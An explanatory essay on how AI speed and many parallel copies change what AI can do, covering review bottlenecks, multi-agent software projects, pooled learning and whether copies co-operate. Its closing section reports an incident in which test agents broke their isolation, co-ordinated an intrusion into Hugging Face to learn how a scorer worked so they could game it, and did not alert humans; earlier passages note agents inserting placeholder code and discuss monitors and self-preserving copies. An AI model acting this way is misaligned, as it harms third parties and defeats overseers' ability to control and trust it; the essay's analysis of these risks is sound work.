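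Special hardware may not be essential. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a 1 October post on Nvidia's company blog, reports that OpenAI's newer flagship model runs at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's chips, but gives no figure in tokens per second.

Companies already offer token generation speeds near the top of Amodei's range and well above Dean's forecast for the end of 2027. But the systems Amodei and Dean had in mind are far more capable than today's, and may be larger and slower to run.

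### Transistors and neurons

An older argument that AI could be fast starts from hardware. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. He defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His main example was a software copy of a human brain that, at 10,000 times normal speed, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

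A language model uses up nearly all of the ten-million-fold speed advantage that processor cycles have over neuron firings. A person thinking at 8.4 tokens a second has time for about 24 neuron firings in a row per token, while a processor running a model at 35 tokens a second goes through about 57 million cycles per token. The brain needs so few steps because its billions of neurons work at the same time and store the strengths of their connections in place. A chip has far fewer circuits working at once and must keep fetching weights from memory.

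The ratio is evidence that physics allows thinking much faster than ours, but it doesn't determine the speed of any particular system, which depends on how many steps a thought takes and how long the machine waits for data. The Cerebras chip, for example, is an entire silicon wafer with memory spread among 900,000 processing cores, so the weights stay beside the circuits that use them. Cerebras states that it runs GPT-5.6 Sol with the same weights and numerical precision as the standard service, and attributes the higher speed to this layout. There may be more such gains to find, but a factor of 14 is far less than ten million.

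On Bostrom's definition, a human-level copy running 90 times as fast as a person would already be superintelligent. A person with enough time could reach any insight the copy had, but the copy might reach it before anyone could respond.

### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the corresponding point about computers in 1967, and engineers now express it as a formula called Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change,

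overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time a job needs and becomes 100 times faster, while the other 10 per cent does not speed up, the whole job runs about 9 times faster (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009)). Even if the thinking were instant, the job would run only 10 times faster.

Cerebras has published a comparison of the fast and standard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on matched samples of work. The fast version produced tokens up to 14 times faster, but it completed professional tasks from the GDPval test, such as preparing legal and financial documents, only 5.6 times faster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that need little besides thinking, it was 6.9 times faster.

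Putting these numbers into the formula suggests that writing tokens took about 88 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks and 92 per cent on the exam. The rest would include reading the input, running tools and waiting for other systems. If the model wrote tokens instantly, the professional tasks would finish about nine times faster than on the standard service. These are a vendor's own results, and if the typical gain in token speed was less than 14-fold, the time not spent writing tokens was a smaller share than calculated here. Still, they are direct evidence that the bottleneck exists even in work done entirely on computers.

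In digital work, though, the fixed part of a task can often be shortened too. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to repair a piece of software: nine hours of reading, thinking and typing, and one hour of waiting for tests. An agent that does the first part 100 times faster finishes in about 65 minutes, nearly all of it waiting. But the tests are also software. If the agent splits them across ten machines and they take six minutes, the whole job takes about 11 minutes, which makes the agent more than 50 times faster than the programmer instead of about 9 times.

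Laboratory work is harder to speed up. Suppose a biology project needs 10 days of thinking and 90 days of growing cells. Thinking 100 times faster reduces the total from 100 days to just over 90. Running more experiments side by side helps only if none of them has to wait for another's result.

### "Thinkism" and the returns to intelligence

In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly called the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone "thinkism". His main examples were curing cancer and extending human life. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the body ages just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because much of the necessary information isn't there. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things are limited by the speed of biological processes. Simulation only partly helps, because a simulation runs faster than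 the real process by leaving things out, and researchers need experiments to learn what they can safely leave out.

Amodei accepts much of this. When he defines powerful AI, he says that the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field would achieve with more intelligence and everything else unchanged. He listed several things that could hold progress back, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions such as the rules for clinical trials.

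Amodei replies that these limits are tighter in the short run than in the long run. A more capable researcher can choose better experiments, invent instruments that collect more data from each one, or find a way to test in a dish what used to require a living animal. In the example above, cutting the cell work from 90 days to 9 would shorten the project far more than any further increase in thinking speed. Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

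Even this optimistic forecast is for only about a tenfold acceleration, from a whole "country of geniuses" thinking at up to 100 times human speed. Kelly and Amodei agree that experiments take time but disagree about how many of them good thinking can make unnecessary. The prediction for biology is untested. Amodei's reply also depends more on better judgement than on speed, so a copy only as good as a human expert would have less to offer. The same limits apply to economic growth, where the slow steps include building factories and power stations.

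In judging whether AI is more dangerous than humans, speed matters most for harm that someone can do entirely through computers. An attack on a network might run at close to machine speed, though an intruder still has to wait for remote servers to answer or for an employee to open an email. Fast thinking doesn't speed up the work with materials, equipment and trial runs involved in making a weapon, so other people have time to notice.

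### When people have to check the work

People are often the slowest part of a process, and when they are there to prevent mistakes, removing them also removes the protection. An ordinary instance writes 35 tokens a second, or about 1,600 words a minute, while a skilled reader manages about 300. About five people would have to read without a break to keep up with it. At 750 tokens a second, more than 100 people would be needed.

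Nobody has to read all of an agent's reasoning, since it does no damage until the agent acts on it. The usual safeguard is to make the agent stop and ask for approval before certain steps, such as sending money, deleting data or changing a live system. This works at any speed, because the agent can't go on without an answer. But the faster the agent, the larger the proportion of time a check adds. Cerebras calculates that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol could finish an hour-long task in just under nine minutes. A five-minute human review would add about 8 per cent to the original time, but more than half to the faster time. Companies that have paid extra for speed will be tempted to drop the review or approve requests without looking at them properly.

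If nothing makes the agent wait, people can only respond afterwards. A single harmful command has always taken less than a second, whether a person or a program issued it. Greater speed shortens the preparation, which is when someone might notice. At 750 tokens a second, a model that uses as many tokens as GPT-5 could finish a 40-hour week of software tasks in 1.5 to 15 hours, if it never had to wait for anything. An agent might therefore plan and carry out a break-in overnight that would take a person a week, leaving colleagues and security staff much less time to spot it.

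Defenders can use the same speed. OpenAI reports that when a system fails, its engineers use the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to read logs, find the likely cause and prepare a fix. This shortens the diagnosis, but OpenAI says the engineers "remain responsible for judgment and deployment." Defenders have to be careful because a bad repair can take down a working system, while attackers can often fail many times without serious consequences. Attackers may therefore get closer to the model's full speed.

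The other option is to have software monitor the agents. Dean expects the leading AI company to use monitoring models that cost about a tenth as much to run as the models they monitor. They would check about half of all input and output, using only 2 to 4 per cent of the company's computing. A monitor can block an action while the agent is attempting it, so people would only need to look at the cases it flags. This arrangement depends on the monitor flagging what a careful person would have flagged.

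## Whether many copies achieve more than one

An operator with spare chips can use them to speed up one instance or run more instances. How much the extra instances add depends on how the work can be divided, so this section considers three kinds of task separately.

Some work consists of *separate jobs*, such as writing a personal message to each of a million people. No message depends on another, so twice as many instances write twice as many messages in the same time. On the 72-chip rack that Epoch AI modelled, 10,000 sessions running together could write all million messages in about 46 minutes, reading 8,000 tokens about each person and writing 1,000. A person who spent ten minutes on each message would need more than 80 years of ordinary working days.

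Other work consists of *repeated tries* at one job, such as searching a program for a security flaw. Only one try has to succeed, so the first extra copies raise the chance of success a lot and later ones add little.

In the remaining cases the job has *dependent steps*. In a long mathematical proof or the design of an operating system, for example, each step may need the result of the one before, and a change to one part can force changes elsewhere. Extra copies then spend much of their time waiting or keeping one another informed. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the number of copies in place of the speed-up, so the work that must be done in sequence limits how much sooner any number of copies can finish.

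Most real projects are a mixture. A project can also change from one kind to another when someone finds a better way to divide it.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in ten tries, 63 per cent in 100 and 95 per cent in 300. A model that almost always fails at a job can therefore become fairly dependable at it if its operator can run a few hundred tries.

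Independence is a poor assumption for copies of one model, because they tend to share blind spots. Suppose the model has a 2 per cent chance per try of finding the flaw in any given program from one half of all programs, and no chance in the other half. Its average success rate is still 1 per cent, but 100 tries on a randomly chosen program now find the flaw only 43 per cent of the time, and even a million tries can't raise that above 50 per cent.

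The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. This is easy for a software flaw, because the operator can try the attack on a test machine. A computer can likewise check a proof written in a formal language. But choosing the best of a hundred drafts of a business plan may take as much skill as writing it.

### Diminishing returns in research

Research combines all three kinds of task. Economists often describe it with the formula

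output ∝ *L*^*λ*

where *L* is the number of researchers working at the same time and *λ* (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, 100 times as many copies produce 10 times the output, and 10,000 times as many produce 100 times the output. At 0.8, 100 times as many copies would produce about 40 times as much.

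Researchers working in parallel may make the same discovery twice, and they have to spend time keeping up with one another's work. It isn't obvious whether AI copies would do better or worse than people in this respect. When a field hires a hundred times as many people, it usually has to take less talented ones, which lowers its returns, whereas the hundredth copy is as able as the first. But identical copies that start from the same information are likely to think of the same ideas, so they may duplicate one another's work more often than people do.

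The value of *λ* affects how an operator should use its chips. In Dean's example, the same chips could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast. If research output is proportional to the speed of each copy times *L*^*λ*, then with *λ* at 0.5 the small, fast team produces about 1.4 times as much as the large, slow one, although it writes only a fifteenth as many tokens. The large team produces more when *λ* is above roughly 0.56. This calculation leaves out the time that researchers spend waiting for experiments, which would hold back the fast team more.

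### Controlled experiments with teams of agents

In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one instance of its model Claude Opus 4 divided a question among several instances of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The system scored about 90 per cent higher than a single Opus 4 on the company's internal tests, and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The result shows that extra instances can be worth running for research questions, but not how much of the gain came from teamwork rather than from more computing.

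Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did separate them. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with, so each member got fewer steps.

The teams had one of four structures. In *independent* teams, the agents worked alone and the software simply joined their answers. In *centralised* teams, a co-ordinating agent handed out the work and checked the results. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated with one another. *Hybrid* teams had a co-ordinator and some direct exchange between members.

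| Tasks | Average score of a single agent | Change with a team, from worst structure to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing real software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Work on a command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

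The changes are relative, so the best teams on financial tasks raised the share completed from 35 to 63 per cent. Averaged over all the results, using a team lowered performance by 0.3 per cent.

The records of the runs show why the results differ so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the co-ordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through these sources in turn and ran out of steps before it had looked at any of them closely. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the supplies, which every agent could already see, and a third make the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents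 used up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is the best supported of their general findings, but decentralised teams still improved a little on a single agent that completed 63 per cent of the office tasks. If the pattern holds, splitting a given task among several agents will help less as models improve, and the benefit will move to harder tasks.

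The average loss of 0.3 per cent doesn't show that extra copies are useless. The experiment compared several agents with one agent on the same total budget, whereas someone with access to millions of copies can add computing with each one. The tasks were also small. The average trial used 4,800 tokens, while GPT-5 typically uses at least 100,000 on software work that takes a person an hour. A single agent can easily keep track of a 4,800-token job, so it needs less help.

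The need to communicate is a bigger problem for large teams. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason he gave is that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Eight people form 28 pairs, and 64 people form 2,016. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the number of reasoning turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled the number of turns. They tested teams of up to nine agents, and one of Google's older models did best with seven and worse with more.

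*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in building web applications. Under the paper's way of organising the work, each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, and more beyond that. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the work, so eight may not be the most productive team size.

### Two large software projects

Engineers have since run teams several times larger on real software. These projects have no control group, but they show in detail where parallel work succeeds.

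*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in early 2026 by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run. Carlini gave them no co-ordinator. Each agent claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and took another task. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under 20,000 dollars.

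At first the agents divided the work easily, because a test suite had hundreds of separate failures and each agent could fix a different one. Then they tried to compile Linux, an operating system whose core is one enormous program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so at that stage they did no better than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different bugs again. This turned a job with dependent steps into a set of separate jobs. But a person thought of this division, and it worked only because a finished compiler already existed to compare with.

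The finished compiler could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and towards the end new features often broke old ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and said it was more like a "competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler.

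A larger project followed in May. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner, whose company Anthropic had bought in December 2025, was the only engineer supervising them.

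The work ran as about 50 *workflows*, automated loops that hand out tasks and collect the results. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each, about 64 in total. For each piece of code, one instance wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning.

The first problem arose about two minutes into the full run, when several instances working in the same folder used commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished changes. Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands and split the instances among four separate copies of the code. The translated code then produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflow sorted by component and divided among the 64 instances.

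The new version passed Bun's entire existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The team later found 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, and has fixed them all.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work. On that estimate, the agents did as much in 11 days as about 100 engineers would have, assuming that many engineers could work together without slowing down. Even at the peak of 64 instances, that is more than one engineer per instance, partly because the instances wrote quickly and worked around the clock. The estimate is a guess by someone with a stake in the result, since Sumner works for the company that sells the model. But even if the true figure were a third as large, the 64 instances would have done the work of more than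 30 engineers.

Translating code suits parallel work unusually well. The design already existed, most of the 1,448 files could go to different instances, and the tests showed when the result was right. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours settling with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and the resulting written guide kept the instances consistent. The Bun port is strong evidence that dozens of copies can achieve far more than one on a large job with a fixed plan and a good test. It is much weaker evidence about jobs where working out the plan is the hard part.

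### When review becomes the limit

Two large studies of software development show how human checking holds back the gains from faster work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. By April 2026 the average active developer made 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after starting, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their more cautious estimate from this comparison is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

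The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment, rather than approving without one, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

So the company got past the limit partly by reviewing less. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as outages and hard-to-maintain code, and some of these might take years to appear.

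The other study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), is much broader. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes to a project, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. The number of finished versions that developers released rose by only about 30 per cent. Four major app stores had somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not grow.

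Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that humans still do. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. If AI effort became ten times cheaper relative to human effort, firms would use only about 1.8 times as much AI effort for each hour of human effort (10^0.25). In the standard formula for this elasticity, if the two kinds of effort start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26 per cent.

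That ceiling holds only while people keep the same role in the process. In the Bun port, other instances did most of the reviewing and one engineer checked samples of it, so human effort did not have to grow with the number of lines of code. Replacing human reviewers is a risk for someone who wants safe and dependable software, but a person using copies to do harm may not care about most of what a reviewer would catch. The low figures for released software therefore probably understate what such a person could do with many copies.

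The app store results suggest another limit on what more copies can achieve. Copies can write any number of apps or messages, but they can't give people more time to use or read them. So even when the jobs are completely separate and output grows in proportion to the number of copies, the value of that output may grow more slowly.

### Pooled learning

Copies could also have an advantage over people in learning. A human expert has to teach each student a skill, but a developer that trains a model to do something new can give the skill to every later instance by installing the new weights.

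Learning can also go in the other direction, from many copies into one set of weights. Developers already train large models this way. They put the same weights on many groups of chips and give each group different examples. Each group calculates how the weights should change to reduce its errors. The system then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each copy also learns from the examples the others processed.

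The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, regards this as a basic difference between digital and biological minds. Hinton calls digital computation "immortal" because the weights do not depend on any particular machine. If the hardware breaks, the same weights can run on another computer and behave the same way. Hinton calls the brain's computation "mortal" because each brain's connections suit its own neurons. Averaging two people's connection strengths would therefore not be useful, even if they could be read. People have to share knowledge through language, and a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, while a single averaged update to a model the size of Kimi K2.6 can change up to a trillion numbers.

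If the trends of 2023 continue to 2030, an organisation could have enough chips for 1.8 million years of work, and so could run well over a million copies at human speed. If a million copies each learned for a day and pooled the results, they would gain a million days of experience, or roughly 2,500 human years.

AI models can already run as many copies, but it is less clear whether many copies achieve more than one. In October 2025, the tokens OpenAI produced with GPT-5 each day were equivalent to 26 million days, or about 72,000 years, of thinking at human speed. GPT-5 did not gain that much experience each day, because its weights stayed the same while people used it, as model weights normally do.

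Suppose a developer did update the weights from everything the instances did. The gain would still be less than the number of years suggests, because averaging has diminishing returns. Each example gives only a noisy indication of how the weights should change. Averaging many examples reduces the noise, but once the direction is clear, more examples add almost nothing to that step. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this with a *critical batch size*. If an update uses *B* examples and the critical size is *C*, the progress made in one step, as a share of the most that any number of examples could give, is approximately

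*B* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

When *B* equals *C*, a step makes half the maximum progress. Ten times as many examples raise this to 91 per cent, so ten times the experience gives only 1.8 times the learning. Training routinely uses batches of millions of tokens, so large numbers of copies can learn together efficiently, up to a point that depends on the task.

Copies that learn at the same time also can't build on one another's lessons until the next update. A person who studied for 2,500 years could learn algebra, then calculus, then physics. If a million copies each studied for a day before pooling their results, they would all start from the same knowledge, and the result would be more like a million people's first algebra lesson. More frequent updates would help, but would require moving very large files of changes between machines all day.

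Instances may learn less from their experience than a student does. A student looks for gaps in their knowledge and chooses what to study next, whereas an instance in use answers whatever users ask, and users tend to bring tasks they expect a model to do well. Often nobody tells the instance whether its answer was right. Pooled learning should therefore work best where instances can practise deliberately and check the results automatically, as in programming and mathematics, and worst where users give no feedback.

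*Continual learning*, in which a model keeps changing its weights as it works, would bring copies closer to pooling what they learn, but it is difficult. Training on new material can damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Users could deliberately teach the model something harmful. A developer that tests a model's safety before release would also have to repeat the tests whenever the weights changed. Even without continual learning, developers can collect material from use and train the next version on it, so what copies learn can reach all of them some months later.

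For now, instances share what they learn mainly by writing it down. Each of Carlini's agents started in a fresh environment without context from earlier sessions, so it had to read progress files that previous agents had kept up to date. An agent stuck on a bug often left a list of the approaches that had failed. Sumner also used written instructions to correct 64 instances at once. Some had started to replace code that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, and to justify their workarounds in long comments. Sumner added to the reviewers' instructions that such code was wrong, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

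No manager could correct 64 people so quickly. But a written rule is more like a memo than a skill. Every new instance has to read it again, it takes up part of the instance's working memory, and it conveys only what someone could put into words.

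## Whether copies act together and fail together

Instances that leave notes for one another can combine their work, but only if they share a goal. Arguments that copies would act as one group tend to merge three ideas, each of which can be true without the others: that copies have the same dispositions, that they share a goal, and that they can co-ordinate.

### Dispositions, goals and co-ordination

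A *disposition* is a tendency to respond to a given situation in a given way. Instances of one model start with the same dispositions because they have the same weights. Two instances share a *goal* if the same outcome would satisfy both. To *co-ordinate*, they must also fit their actions together, which usually requires a way to communicate or a rule that both follow.

Suppose an operator has two instances of a model play chess against each other and tells each to win. They have the same dispositions, since either would tend to play the same move in the same position, but opposing goals. Developers have used this for years to train game-playing programs, which play millions of games against copies of themselves.

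Now suppose the operator tells each of two instances to preserve itself, on a computer that has room for only one. If both take "itself" to mean the running session, they are rivals, even though their instructions are identical. If both take it to mean the weights, they share a goal, and it doesn't matter which session continues. Because the instances have the same weights, they will probably interpret the instruction the same way, but that could be the interpretation that makes them rivals.

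Copies that share a goal still have to co-ordinate. If both instances accept that one session must end, they have to settle which. Two exact copies in identical situations would both give way or both carry on, so they need something to tell them apart, such as a number from the operator or a random draw. Similarity, which helps when copies need to do the same thing, is an obstacle when they need to do different things, as when Carlini's agents all fixed the same bug.

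### Why copies might co-operate

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes the most detailed case that copies could share goals and keep to them. The paper is about uploads, and in its scenario an owner checks the loyalties of a saved upload using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Every copy made from it starts with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, so the owner deletes each copy after a short period of work and starts a fresh one. This gives the owner any number of workers with stable, identical motives.

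The scheme requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept it. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Competition would favour such minds because an owner could replace a tired worker with a rested copy at any moment. A group that accepted replacement could therefore do more work on the same hardware and outbid other uploads for computing power.

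Shulman also considers a war in which one side could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. Ordinary individuals on that side would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses from the saved state, so the threat of retaliation would deter it much less.

Operators of language models already carry out part of this scheme when they routinely end sessions and start new ones, which requires nobody's consent. But developers lack what the first step requires, a saved state whose loyalties they have reliably established.

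Copies might also co-operate without a shared goal. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide, without communicating, whether to co-operate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both co-operate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gets a player more points whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3. But an instance that knows the other player is an exact copy in the same position might reason that both will make the same choice. On that reasoning, they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each, so it should co-operate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" in 1983.

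The copy does not have to be exact. If it makes the same choice with probability *q*, then

expected points from co-operating = 3*q*

expected points from defecting = *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

Co-operating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Language models generate text partly at random, so *q* would be below 100 per cent even for two instances with identical instructions, but it could easily be above 71 per cent.

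Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Whatever the copy has already decided, defecting earns more. Defenders reply that an instance persuaded by this objection should expect its copy to be persuaded too, so both will defect and get 1 point. People seldom reason as Hofstadter hoped. When he put a game with these payoffs to 20 friends, 14 defected. The reasoning also doesn't help the two chess players, because no result of their game is better for both.

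### Reasons to doubt it

An instance's behaviour depends on its instructions and information as well as the weights it shares with other copies. If a buyer and a seller each used an instance of the same model to negotiate, the two instances would have opposing instructions. Even instances with the same instructions have different information after hours of separate work, so one can less safely assume that another will make the same choice.

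Selfish aims are a further obstacle to co-operation, because each copy would pursue them for itself and become a rival to the others. Sotala's case for perfect co-operation therefore depends on minds built without self-interest.

An instance also has no reliable way to know whether a sender is a copy, because it receives text and anyone can write "I am another instance of you." If instances co-operated with every sender who claimed to be a copy, a person or a rival system could exploit them by making that claim. A digital signature can prove that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender runs on the same weights or has the same instructions.

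Shulman was building on Robin Hanson's work on uploads, and Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agrees that shared values make co-ordination easier, but argues that they may not help much, since even minds with identical values can co-ordinate badly. In nature and in human organisations, values are well matched in small units, such as teams, and much less so in large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs would become less alike, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. He also argues that most of the gains Shulman describes would be easier to get through property, contracts and trade. Hanson expects copies trained for one kind of work to co-ordinate somewhat better than people do, without forming a group the size of a civilisation.

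The point about merging applies less to language models, because instances share what they learn mainly by writing it down. But it is just as true of them that shared values don't guarantee good co-ordination.

Few experiments test this directly. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a *public goods game*, in which each player decides how many points to put into a common pot. The pot grows and the players split it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own points and still taking a share of the pot. The researchers told a model that it was playing against "another AI agent" in some games and against itself in others.

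In the first two studies, telling models they were facing themselves changed their contributions in five or six of the nine combinations of prompts, by at most 4 points. Models prompted to serve the collective usually gave less when told this, and models prompted to be selfish usually gave more. In a third study, four instances of the same model played one another, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more under every prompt when told it was playing itself.

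If models generally reasoned that a copy would choose as they did, telling them that their opponent was a copy should have raised their contributions under every prompt. Sonnet 4's results in the third study fit that prediction, but the overall pattern does not. The studies used 2025 models playing for points of no value, so the results are weak evidence of what agents would do with more at stake.

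### The Hugging Face incident

Much stronger evidence of large-scale co-operation comes from an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

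OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators inferred that the agents wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon learned how to produce correct answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. According to an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the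 busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer, including about 60 for whom it was the main motive, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. The scorer OpenAI used didn't check how answers were produced, so the check the agents were trying to get round didn't exist.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the intrusion were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale. OpenAI's technical report also names two models and attributes the intrusion mainly to the internal one.

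Few agents stayed out once they knew of the attack. Of the 533 active on the message board as the attack accelerated, over 90 per cent joined. The investigators describe one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Many others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. However, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6 per cent of those launched, and most had impossible tasks and had gone looking for a way to cheat, so we can't infer from their behaviour how a typical instance would have responded.

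The agents organised themselves well in some respects. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed parts of their assignments on. They developed rules for claiming work and for asking others to hold off, but the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then took their silence for consent. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an action nobody wanted, after which some agents began to sign their messages. This fits Hanson's doubts about co-ordination fairly well, though 700 agents in one operation is more than most human teams have.

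Their willingness to help one another is harder to explain. A general way to fool the scorer would have benefited every agent with an impossible task, whether or not it had contributed. Sotala expects self-interested members of a large group to leave the work to others in this situation, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of that. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail. Many of those agents already expected to fail, so they had little to lose. But one still had most of its computing budget and gave it up after others urged it to.

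This behaviour resembles Shulman's superorganism, but copying may not be the cause, because OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said in interviews that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. OpenAI says it intends agents to stay isolated in most training and testing, but lets them delegate work and communicate in a fraction of cases. Agents had also used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and if those boards helped them succeed, training could have strengthened the habit. Instances of a second model also joined in, so identical weights were not required. To isolate the effect of copying, someone would have to repeat the test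 with agents built on many unrelated models.

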